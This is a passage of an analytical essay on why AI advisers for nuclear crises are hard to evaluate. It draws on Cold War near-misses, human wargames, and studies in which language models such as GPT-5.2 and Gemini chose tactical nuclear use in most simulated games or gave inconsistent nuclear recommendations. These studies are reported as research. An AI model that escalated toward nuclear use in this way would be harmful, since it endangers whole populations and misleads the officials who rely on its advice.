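The correct judgement is more certain for the alarm of 26 September 1983. A new Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were coming, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The United States had launched nothing. According to Messmer, the system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. The alarm can therefore be used to test an adviser that only has to say whether an attack is under way. But it is one of many false alarms already on record, and it cannot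 show whether the adviser would recognise a real attack.

Accounts differ on what Petrov saw. Messmer writes that the system reported five missiles, and that Petrov doubted the alarm because the United States was unlikely to attack with so few. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, writes of a "mass launch". An evaluator would have to choose one version as the input, and an adviser given a mass launch would lack Petrov's main reason for doubt. It could still use his other reason, that the system was new and little tested. Both reasons were good that night, but doubting small attacks would be dangerous as a rule, because an attacker who knew of it could begin with five missiles.

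The right recommendation is also less clear than the right classification. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol, so by his own service's standard he had given the wrong answer. Messmer credits him with saving the world. Miles stresses that the General Staff accepted Petrov's verdict straight away, and takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders were not expecting an attack. It could equally mean that they didn't trust the satellites, as Miles also mentions. How close the alarm came to causing a war depends on what those commanders would have done if Petrov had reported it as real.

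### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 is the only one of the three events with a historical record of something very like an AI adviser's task. In November 1983 NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. During the exercise American signals intelligence picked up an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that included preparations for immediate nuclear use. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) explains that American commanders would ordinarily have responded with similar steps. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, assessed the situation and advised against doing so. The commander took his advice and left the forces as they were, and no war broke out.

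Whether the recommendation mattered depends on how frightened the Soviets were. The case for real danger rests largely on American records collected by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, after more than 75 interviews, had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The archive also cites a confidential Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, whose author complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a large-scale attack.

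Miles considers the war scare a myth. Many accounts of it rely on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. He remembered an alarming telegram from Moscow that nobody has found in the archives. Miles lists the scholarship on the other side in a thirty-three-line footnote, but those works are weaker evidence than their number suggests if many of them depend on Gordievsky.

East German and Czechoslovak intelligence files suggest less alarm. They show that both services understood Able Archer was an exercise and knew much of its script in advance. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the scenario moved to nuclear use, which suggests that it did not fear the exercise was cover for an attack. The Soviet Politburo discussed domestic business at its next meeting.

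Miles also looks at Project RYaN, which other historians describe as the source of the Soviet alarm. Its designers wanted computers to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from indicators such as unusually full car parks at government buildings and the mass slaughter of livestock. The project was still at the research stage in 1983, and its designers did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Soviet leaders would have been very unlikely to start a war based on its warnings.

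Miles makes a convincing case that the Soviet leadership did not consider a pre-emptive strike. But much of the Soviet record remains closed, and officials who recall that they were never afraid may have reasons to say so. Miles also accepts that some Soviet forces raised their alert level, so leaders in Moscow could have been calm while air force units in East Germany were preparing for possible war. Perroots was asking what would have happened if American forces had begun an alert of their own, and we cannot learn that from how Soviet leaders behaved when those forces did not.

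Holding still looks like good advice on either account, but an evaluator wouldn't know whether to take a point off an adviser that recommended matching the alert or reject it altogether. That adviser proposed a routine and probably harmless signal if Miles is right, but something that might have started a nuclear war if the advisory board was right.

The evidence is also still changing. In 2021 the State Department published Perroots's account in its official history of American foreign policy. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the department had later removed, without public notice, the fifteen-page appendix containing the account. The removal came after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. In the remaining text, the department acknowledges that official views of the episode differed significantly and changed over time.

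Miles, citing Gavin, observes that there are so few cases of this kind that reinterpreting one changes our understanding of them all. For example, Michaels lists Able Archer among the thirteen wars and crises with a nuclear side, but then describes the episode as closer to a myth, relying on Miles's *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

### Luck or prudence

The same disagreement extends to the whole record of near-misses. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than most people think, that the world has been lucky, and that individuals who ignored protocol sometimes prevented disaster. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink" – really?*, reviewed several dozen alleged crises and technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Tertrais argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible and careful,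 and the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Michaels cites the same article for the claim that nobody has produced evidence, beyond raised alerts, vague threats and contingency plans, that any state intended to use nuclear weapons.

Separating deliberate from inadvertent use resolves some of this conflict. Tertrais and Michaels have a strong case that leaders have not wanted to use nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues worry mainly about use that leaders did not want, or that they would order because of a mistake. Both could be right. The remaining disagreement is over whether an event like Petrov's alarm shows that a faulty system was one officer's judgement away from catastrophe, or that a system designed with a human in it worked because the human did his job.

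More facts about that night might narrow the gap but would not eliminate it, because calling the event "close" is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. A historian can count the safeguards that failed and those that held, but nobody can observe how often the remaining ones would have held in a hundred repeats of the same alarm.

This disagreement affects what an adviser should learn from the record and which advice should count as correct when it is tested on these events. If Lewis and colleagues are right, an adviser should sometimes tell officers to depart from procedure, because following it would have meant passing on a false alarm. If Tertrais is right, procedure and professional caution have worked well, and an adviser that encouraged officers to improvise would make matters worse.

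### A test that rewards doing nothing

Even if historians settled all these disputes, every one of the crises would still have ended without nuclear use. A program that printed "do not use nuclear weapons" whatever the input would match the outcome of every case on Kroenig's, Michaels's and Lewis's lists. It would also match the outcome of any added crisis that ended the same way.

Advice never to use nuclear weapons may be right, and governments would not need an AI to give it, but it settles few of the choices that leaders face in a crisis. None of the main options in the Cuban missile crisis began with a nuclear strike. Kennedy's advisers needed help choosing among a blockade, an air strike and a bargain, and a program that always recommended nuclear restraint would not have helped them choose.

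Peaceful endings do not help evaluators judge these smaller choices either. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world to deter Soviet intervention, and no nuclear war followed. In November 1983, American air forces in Europe kept their alert level unchanged, and again no nuclear war followed. Judged only by their outcomes, both choices were right. There may be good reasons to raise the alert in one crisis and not the other, but because the outcomes were the same, an evaluator would have to get those reasons from a theory of how crises work.

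Evaluators could score advice on an outcome that varies more, such as whether a state achieved its aims. Kroenig's data include such outcomes. But an adviser that scored well might have learned to recommend gambles that happened to succeed, and its score would not reflect the small extra risk of war that each gamble carried.

A good outcome does not prove that the decision was good. *1983's close brush with nuclear war* quotes the presidential board's description of Perroots's decision as "fortuitous, if ill informed". His choice turned out well, but he made it without knowing how extensive the Soviet preparations were. If an AI adviser gave the same recommendation from the same incomplete information, evaluators would have to decide whether they were rewarding its judgement or its luck.

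Evaluators could instead ask experts to grade an adviser's reasoning and ignore the outcome. This may be the best method available for many questions, but Able Archer shows how far the experts' grades could diverge. In May 1984 the US intelligence community concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Six years later a presidential board re-examined American intelligence records, interviewed officials, and concluded that the 1984 assessment had understated the danger. Both groups were well informed and had access to secret files, yet they disagreed about what the Soviet side had believed. Experts would have to settle that question before they could judge anyone's advice.

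Even if past cases could be marked perfectly, conditions have changed since they happened. In 1962 much of the American and Soviet nuclear force still consisted of bombers, which took hours to reach their targets. By 1983, according to Miles, the Soviet warning system gave at most 25 minutes' notice. The Pershing II missiles that the United States began to deploy in Europe that winter shortened the time further, and a CIA analysis published by the National Security Archive concluded that they had given Moscow another incentive to strike first once it judged NATO nuclear use imminent. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020) counts eight states that have built the bomb since the United States did. It also suggests that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war, which would make the most relevant case one of the most outdated.

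Michaels's argument leads to the same difficulty. He reasons that leaders have refused to use nuclear weapons in every crisis so far, so a believable story of nuclear use has to involve circumstances considerably worse than in any of those crises, or a factor that none of them contained. This is a fair demand of people who write war scenarios, but it implies that the crisis in which an adviser would matter most will differ from every crisis on record in the respect that makes nuclear use possible. The reframing therefore gives evaluators many more cases to study, but also a reason to think those cases are unrepresentative. The third premise still holds if it is limited to cases that have known answers and resemble the crisis to come.

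### Learning from near-histories

Other organisations also have to learn from rare events. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how they do it. One method is to learn more from a single event by examining it in more detail and from more points of view. Another is to study near-histories, which are events that almost happened, such as a collision that two aircraft narrowly avoided. Near-collisions are more common than collisions and reveal many of the same weaknesses, so an airline that studies them can learn faster, and with fewer deaths, than one that waits for collisions.

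March and colleagues saw that near-misses are ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, the airline can conclude that its flights are dangerous, because the aircraft came so close, or that they are safe, because the pilot avoided it. Lewis and Tertrais have the same disagreement about nuclear near-misses, and even a detailed account of a single incident may not resolve it.

Some lessons from 1983 hold whether or not Soviet leaders were afraid. After Perroots retired, two senior CIA officials reviewed his complaint. They accepted that Washington needed to give commanders in the field more timely and accurate warning, since another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert that led to escalation. Near-misses are good at exposing faults like this, such as a report that fails to reach the person who needs it or a signal that the other side may misread.

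Evaluators could also use these near-misses to test an AI adviser. They might give it the information Perroots had and check whether it raises the possibility that the Soviet alert was a response to NATO's own exercise, or give it Petrov's alarm and check whether it asks how well the satellites have been tested. Missing these points would show a serious fault, but a system that raised them might only be repeating what it had read about Perroots and Petrov.

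Detailed questions also have firmer answers than broad ones. Historians may never agree on whether the world came close to war in November 1983, but an adviser that treated the Pershing 1A missiles in West Germany as a threat to Moscow would be wrong, because their range was at most 740 kilometres. Evaluators could build a much larger test by breaking each crisis into many such questions.

The gain is smaller than the number of questions suggests, because answers about the same crisis tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians correct for this with a simple formula. If a test has k crises with m questions each, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same crisis, the test is worth about

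km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent questions. With 20 crises and 50 questions on each, there are 1,000 questions in all. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 64 independent ones. If an adviser that understands a crisis gets everything about it right and one that misunderstands it gets everything wrong, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 questions are worth 20. However large the test, it would also measure mainly whether the adviser gets facts and inferences right, and leaders could still receive bad advice from a system that did both well.

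March and colleagues did not promise that organisations using their methods would reach valid conclusions, or even consistent agreement. They also described a tension between interpreting history correctly and getting people to accept a common interpretation. Officials building a test for a nuclear adviser would feel this tension strongly, because they need a single answer key before they can score anything. They could adopt the intelligence community's view of 1984 or the presidential board's view of 1990, and either would give them precise scores, but whether an adviser passed would depend partly on which group's view had prevailed.

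## What simulated crises can and cannot test

The designer of a simulated crisis decides what the adversary intends, what the sensors show and who knows what, so evaluators don't have to settle historians' disputes or worry that newly opened archives will change the facts. The designer can also rerun the same crisis with one thing changed. But the designer has to decide what each choice leads to, and nobody knows what it would lead to in a real nuclear crisis.

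A simulation could help test an AI adviser in three ways. It could supply scenarios to put to the adviser. It could show what people do in those scenarios, so that evaluators can compare the adviser's decisions with human ones. It could also let evaluators watch how the adviser behaves as it plays through a crisis. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these uses, although a simulation good enough for one may be useless for another.

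### Scenarios that skip the hardest decision

Michaels asks why nuclear use is so common in scenarios when it has not happened in war since 1945. Michaels's explanation is that planners write scenarios to work out what to do once a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, so they take for granted a decision that leaders in a real crisis still have to make.

In 2015, for example, General Khalid Kidwai, a former head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, described an Indian attack with eight or nine armoured brigades and argued that Pakistan needed short-range nuclear weapons to counter it. Michaels objects that Pakistan has large conventional forces, which could at least wear down such an attack, and that India would have to occupy a hostile country of 240 million people. If evaluators gave Kidwai's scenario to an AI adviser and it recommended a conventional defence, Kidwai and Michaels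 might disagree about whether the answer was correct, and the scenario wouldn't show which of them was right.

The choice of scenarios also affects an adviser's score. Suppose an adviser gives seriously wrong advice in 2 per cent of mild crises and 30 per cent of severe ones. If a tenth of the test scenarios are severe, its overall error rate is 4.8 per cent. If half are severe, the rate is 16 per cent. Nobody knows what mixture of crises will occur, so the test's designer has to choose one.

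Writing more scenarios is getting easier. Panda and Reddie think language models could do much of the work of preparing a wargame, such as drafting the updates that put pressure on players, anticipating players' questions, and checking the plot for inconsistencies. Evaluators could produce thousands of scenarios this way. But if the model that writes them learned from the same texts as the adviser, the scenarios may leave out what the adviser overlooks.

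### Two games at RAND

People have played nuclear crisis games since the 1950s, and how they behave depends a great deal on the game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs two games from the archives of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. RAND's mathematicians built one, and its social scientists built the other in response.

The mathematicians wanted a tool that could eventually test real Cold War strategies. Over two weeks, their players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple economies and could see one another's boards. A table fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb. In one row, an attack destroyed half of a country's capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its military forces. The players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other with hydrogen bombs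 early on, and the player in charge of a "synthetic Middle East" then occupied both.

The social scientists thought this absurd. They played their own game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each region ran the governments, and three senior American diplomats joined the last play. Teams could try anything the referees found plausible. They sent their moves secretly through the referees, who could leak them, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced famines, deaths of leaders and other events that no government controls. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four plays. W. P. Davison later wrote that participants acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility".

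*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the social scientists' emotions and made them careful. This is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. The article concedes that the cause of the mathematicians' readiness to use the bomb is uncertain, and that they may simply have been testing the limits of the game. The players were also different people. The social scientists told every team except the American one to act as it thought its government would, so a Soviet team that expected Moscow to be cautious would have held back regardless of how its members felt. Four games are also too few to show that nuclear use was rare. By the calculation used earlier for a perfect record, four games without nuclear use are compatible with nuclear use in up to 53 per cent of games.

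Whatever the cause, two groups in the same organisation simulated the same confrontation within about two years of each other and got opposite results. A cautious AI adviser would have looked timid if evaluators had used the mathematicians' play as their human benchmark, but normal if they had used the social scientists' play.

The social scientists' design spread to universities and the State Department. The political scientist Reid Pauly later examined 26 games from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played between 1958 and 1972, and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Diplomats, officers and professional strategists were more reluctant to use them than other players. A benchmark based on such games therefore also depends on who plays, and leaders in a real crisis may differ from all of these groups.

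### The same question, asked two ways

Modern researchers can run far more games. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyses 425 plays of an online game called SIGNAL. Three players compete for five rounds on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons and Orange has none. Players score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and losing as little territory as possible. In each round they place tokens and lay cards face down, which lets them threaten or bluff, then choose which of those cards to play. The players were a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), drawn partly from a Berkeley laboratory and partly from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

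Reddie and Goldblum tested whether specialised nuclear weapons, such as those with a low explosive yield, make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they had the specialised ones as well. The odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher with the specialised weapons, a difference that chance could easily produce.

They then put the question to 208 people in a survey. Respondents read about a crisis that began with a foreign military base, went on to a cyberattack and ended with a nuclear threat, and they advised their leader what to do. This time the specialised weapons made a large difference. The regression results imply that about 33 per cent of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only high-yield weapons, and about 64 per cent when they also had specialised ones. Part of the gap may come from the format, since respondents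 could recommend as many options as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people who ranked nuclear use first, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Evaluators who wanted a human benchmark for an AI adviser would have to choose between these results. The survey is closer to an adviser's job, because respondents made recommendations for someone else to act on, whereas players in the game faced the consequences of their own decisions. Reddie and Goldblum acknowledge that researchers would ideally validate a new method against the empirical record, and that they used a survey because that record is so thin. Their comparison shows that the two methods can disagree, but not which is closer to what leaders would do. Even if the methods had agreed, both could have been wrong.

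Players also used nuclear weapons far more often in SIGNAL than leaders have in real crises. The regression results imply that players used them in about 73 per cent of games, or about 63 per cent if we drop the final round, when players knew that nobody could retaliate. No leader used them in the thirteen wars and crises that Michaels names. If leaders used nuclear weapons in even half of such crises, the chance of seeing no use in thirteen would be about 1 in 8,000.

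*AI Arms and Influence* raises the possibility that nuclear restraint looks robust only because of survivorship bias, since the crises on record are the ones that ended without nuclear use. This worry is reasonable for all-out nuclear war, which might leave few people to record it, but less convincing for a single tactical weapon, because plenty of people would have survived to write about it. A better defence of the games is that they may represent crises much worse than any so far, which Michaels thinks a believable scenario must do. A high rate of nuclear use could then be realistic. But evaluators cannot tell from the rate alone whether the players were reckless or the crisis was severe.

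In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) supports games of this kind, arguing that wargames have more external validity than surveys. He thinks their findings are more likely to hold in the real world because players are immersed in a contest and face the results of their choices. That may well be true in general, but for nuclear use there are no leaders' decisions in comparable crises to check it against. Rautenbach also recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The game clearly persuaded people, but nobody can know whether a real war would have gone the same way.

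Rautenbach's proposal avoids some of this difficulty. He wants researchers to run many games with and without AI decision support and compare what the players do. Evaluators could extend this by planting a recommendation that contradicts the evidence in the game and counting how many players follow it. This test has a right answer because the designer knows the recommendation is wrong, but it measures the players' trust in the adviser more than the quality of its advice.

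Even perfect data on how leaders decide would be a limited benchmark. A government presumably wants an adviser to help its leaders judge better than they would alone. An adviser that always agreed with human players would add little, and if an adviser disagreed with them, the benchmark could not show who was right. Jensen and colleagues cite a study of a simulated US–China conflict in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That may be a fault in the models, but calling it one assumes that the experts' restraint was wise, which the game did not test.

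### Language models at the table

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had language models play both sides of simulated crises between two fictional states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each controlling one state. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

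The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games (95 per cent) and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the opponent, even a minimal concession.

The game's rules explain some of these figures, which alarmed many people. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright, so players had a reason to out-escalate their opponents. The game also had an accident rule, which gave any action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Three games reached strategic nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it. Only Gemini chose strategic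 nuclear war deliberately. The models' instructions also mattered, since in one scenario a player's instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again".

The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in a scenario about an alliance, the game lasted forty turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne's comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the headline figure of 95 per cent. Researchers could rerun the games with a rule that rewarded both sides for avoiding nuclear use, to find out how much of that figure comes from the models and how much from the scoring. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises.

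### A benchmark without an answer key

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark takes almost the opposite approach. Jensen and colleagues gave models one question at a time, with a fixed set of answers. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 concern escalation, 25 concern arms control, 25 concern stopping another state from getting nuclear weapons, and 25 concern deciding whether to build them. In an escalation scenario, the model recommends one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. In one scenario, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal.

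Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios from academic studies and databases of past crises, removing details that would identify a particular case. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid. Their review suggests the scenarios are realistic, but the officers did not supply correct answers.

The benchmark covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5-300B, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, which Jensen and colleagues accessed between July and October 2026. The share of escalation responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

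When the decision-maker was North Korea, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be strategically appropriate. To separate bias from good judgement, they would need a neutral standard for how often North Korea ought to make nuclear threats, and there isn't one.

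The models' answers were also inconsistent. When researchers asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of prompts and Gemini on 13 per cent. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee good advice.

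The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has neither an answer key nor human answers for comparison. They explain that even experts can disagree starkly, so a human baseline would require responses from a wide range of people. They recommend that future researchers collect expert answers as a baseline for what people tend to choose and how far they agree. This would be valuable, but it would not establish which answers are correct. If 60 per cent of experts chose a conventional threat and 40 per cent chose no escalation, a model that chose no escalation might still be right despite being in the minority.

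Fixed answers also hide some disagreement. In a smaller check, the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, and models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. All fourteen of these responses on arms control proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options did not allow. The two scenario writers then tried to match each of the 40 proposals to one of the original options. At least one writer chose the model's usual answer in 28 cases, but both did in only 20. Scoring open-ended advice will be even harder, since the two specialists who wrote the questions read some of these answers differently.

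GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results show how much the format matters. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in *AI Arms and Influence*, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation responses in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a player many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about sixteen turns, and a 2 per cent chance on each of sixteen independent turns gives about a 28 per cent chance of at least one use. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the deadlines, the opponent, and the scenarios. Neither figure measures GPT-5.2's "true" willingness to recommend nuclear weapons, just as the two RAND games did not reveal the true willingness of Americans.

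These results also come from particular versions of the models, and a finding about GPT-5.2, whether reassuring or alarming, may not hold for its successors. Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he tested soon, and developers have since released stronger ones. Evaluators therefore have to run the same questions again whenever a model changes. Simulations let them do this, which is an advantage over relying on history.

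### What data about models are good for

Panda and Reddie object to wargaming with models as the players. They regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement under uncertainty and pressure, in which the players' reasons matter as much as their moves. In their view, researchers who replace people with models make a category error, because they treat the game as a search for the best strategy. These researchers collect data about language models but learn little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Reddie is also one of the two researchers behind SIGNAL, so he makes this objection as someone who favours experiments with games.

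Panda and Reddie are not surprised that models escalate. The training data includes the classic works on deterrence and many official statements in which states overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if the adversary believes it. Officials express more doubt in private, and much of what they say privately never reaches the training data. This explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie admit that reasoning about how such material affects models is very uncertain.

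Their objection is strong against using models as substitutes for human leaders, but weaker against testing an AI adviser, because the evaluator then wants data about the model. If a model tends to recommend nuclear threats, officials should know that before they let it draft options. But the objection applies again when evaluators ask whether the advice would work. Suppose an adviser recommends a firm warning, and the simulated adversary backs down. If another model played the adversary, the evaluator has learned that the warning worked on that model, but not whether it would work on a human leader.

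*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written by guest contributor Leo Keay for the London defence institute RUSI, takes a more favourable view of using language models to simulate crises. Keay supplies a language model with doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, and has it weigh escalation against restraint in crises such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Repeating this hundreds of times under different conditions produces a range of outcomes. In these runs, nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a regional conventional war, rather than when the state was collapsing. Nuclear strikes usually stayed limited, and clear victories were rare.

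Keay describes the goal as exploration, not prediction, and argues that such simulations make assumptions more visible. That seems right, and making them visible doesn't require any real nuclear crises. If limited strikes stay limited in most runs but escalate when the simulated leaders lose contact with their forces, then the original result depended on reliable communications, which an analyst may have taken for granted. The simulation cannot establish whether communications would survive, but the analyst now knows to investigate that.

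It is harder to accept the RUSI article's further point that human exercises and political-military analysis corroborated the simulated results about when nuclear use is most plausible. Keay had built insights from both into the approach, and the model was given wargaming findings, so some agreement was likely. Corroboration would mean more if the exercises had played no part in the design. A claim about when nuclear use is most plausible is also close to a prediction, and Panda and Reddie's objection applies fully to predictions.

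### Why more runs do not mean more cases

Keay suggests that AI analysts could one day examine millions of scenarios. Doing so would mostly measure the simulation more precisely, and would do little to make up for the small number of real crises in history.

Suppose an adviser gives seriously wrong advice in 3 per cent of simulated crises and would do so in 15 per cent of real ones. A hundred runs would let an evaluator estimate the simulated rate to within about three percentage points, and ten thousand would narrow that margin to about a third of a point. The evaluator would then be much more confident in an estimate that was still about twelve points too low for real crises. More runs reduce only the random error, and measuring the gap between simulated and real crises would require real cases.

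Even within a simulation, repeating questions adds less information than it seems to. The benchmark collected about 29,600 escalation responses from each model, all from the same 76 scenarios. By the formula given earlier for correlated questions, these are equivalent to only about 252 independent responses if the correlation within a scenario is 0.3. Asking every question fifty times instead of five would raise this to about 253, because the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by the correlation. Jensen and colleagues allow for this by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis. To learn more, they would need new scenarios, preferably from other writers, since two people with similar training wrote all 76.

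In *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), a RAND study of military models, James Hodges and James Dewar argued that analysts can validate a model's predictions only if the situation it represents meets four conditions: people must be able to observe and measure it; its structure must stay constant over time; its structure must also stay constant despite changes in conditions the model leaves out; and analysts must be able to collect ample data for testing predictions.

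The path of a shell meets all four conditions. Gunners can measure where it lands, the laws of motion do not change from year to year, the gunner's mood does not affect its flight, and armies can fire as many shells as they like. Even simulations of a nuclear warhead can use measurements from past explosive tests.

A nuclear crisis meets none of the conditions well. Observers can record alerts and troop movements, but what leaders believed may remain in dispute for decades, as it has for Able Archer. The number of nuclear states, the weapons and the warning times have all changed since 1962. Factors that a model leaves out, such as a leader's temperament or a submarine that has lost contact with home, could decide the outcome. Data are also scarce. A better simulation might include more of the omitted factors, but there would still be too little data to show that it had included the right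 ones.

Hodges and Dewar still saw uses for models that fail these conditions. Analysts can use them to prompt new ideas, to train people, or to support an argument that holds even under favourable assumptions. None of these uses requires the model to predict correctly. Analysts go wrong when they use a model for one of these purposes and then trust its output as a forecast.

### Failing an adviser is easier than passing one

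A simulation can still give officials a good reason to reject an adviser. Suppose they require that it never recommend a nuclear strike based on one unconfirmed warning. If it does so in a single simulated crisis, that proves it breaks the rule. But following the rule in a thousand simulated crises would not prove that it always will, even if the adviser could not tell it was being tested.

The failure has to be one that would matter outside the simulation. A model that out-escalates its opponent in a game that awards territory for escalation may only be playing the game well. But if an adviser misreads a short, clearly written scenario, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a crisis, where reports arrive late, contradict one another and may be deliberate deceptions. This argument is of a kind that Hodges and Dewar allowed, since it requires the simulation to be easier than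 reality but not accurate.

Inconsistent answers are an intermediate case. Leaders who received a nuclear recommendation from DeepSeek would surely want to know that the same question might produce a non-nuclear one a minute later, and this inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on any single answer. But Jensen and colleagues do not set an acceptable level of consistency, and they ran the models at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets chance affect each answer. A developer could lower the temperature and get more consistent answers without improving the advice, so consistency gained this way would not be evidence that the answers were right.

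Suppose officials have a hundred candidate advisers. Forty have a fault that simulations can expose, and twenty have a different fault that appears only in a real crisis. If the two faults are unrelated, about eight advisers have both. Perfect simulated tests would remove all forty with the visible fault and leave sixty, of which about twelve would have the hidden one. This would greatly reduce the chance of picking an adviser with at least one of these faults, from 52 per cent to 20 per cent. But the chance of picking one with the hidden fault would stay at 20 per cent. In practice, officials would not know how common the hidden fault was, since they could learn that only from real crises.

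GPT-5.2's behaviour in *AI Arms and Influence* shows how a fault can stay hidden until conditions change. In games without a deadline, the model used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. Evaluators who had seen only those games might have worried that it was too passive. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of the scenarios. He found the change because he included deadlines. A real crisis will differ from the simulations in ways that no designer anticipated, and an adviser that has passed every test may behave just as differently there.

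## Whether older and narrower kinds of AI escape the problem

Most simulated crises that researchers have run with AI used language models, but the complaint that nobody can test software for nuclear war is about forty years old. Computer scientists first made it about ordinary programs written entirely by people.

### Parnas on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising on this software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays he submitted with his resignation.

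The software would have to recognise targets whose flight characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. The enemy would also be trying to break the network it ran on, so nobody could predict which parts would still be working. The battle would be over too soon for programmers to repair the software in use, as they had done on Navy ships after flying out by helicopter. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand, and according to Parnas, no large software system had ever gone into service without such tests. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and some faults still showed up only in battle.

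Parnas thought that software needed this testing more than other products did. If a bridge bends slightly under fifty tonnes, it will bend only a little more under fifty-one, because small changes in load cause small changes in the result. In software, one changed digit can make a program follow a path that nobody has tested, and a large program has far too many paths to test them all.

Parnas trusted rule-based AI even less than badly organised conventional programs. Its builders asked experts for their rules of thumb, then added another rule whenever they found a case the existing ones didn't cover. The resulting program's behaviour was hard to predict. The method also requires experts, and Parnas doubted that anyone could look at missiles in flight and reliably tell the warheads from the decoys.

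Other computer scientists replied at the time that no law of their field makes a program unreliable just because nobody can test it in wartime. They also argued that size was no obstacle, since AT&T's telephone-switching software ran to nearly 50 million lines and worked. These are fair answers to the claim that such a system could never work, but weaker answers to Parnas's conclusion about testing, that nobody could ever be confident the system would work. The telephone example even supports him, because callers test a telephone network every day and complain when it fails.

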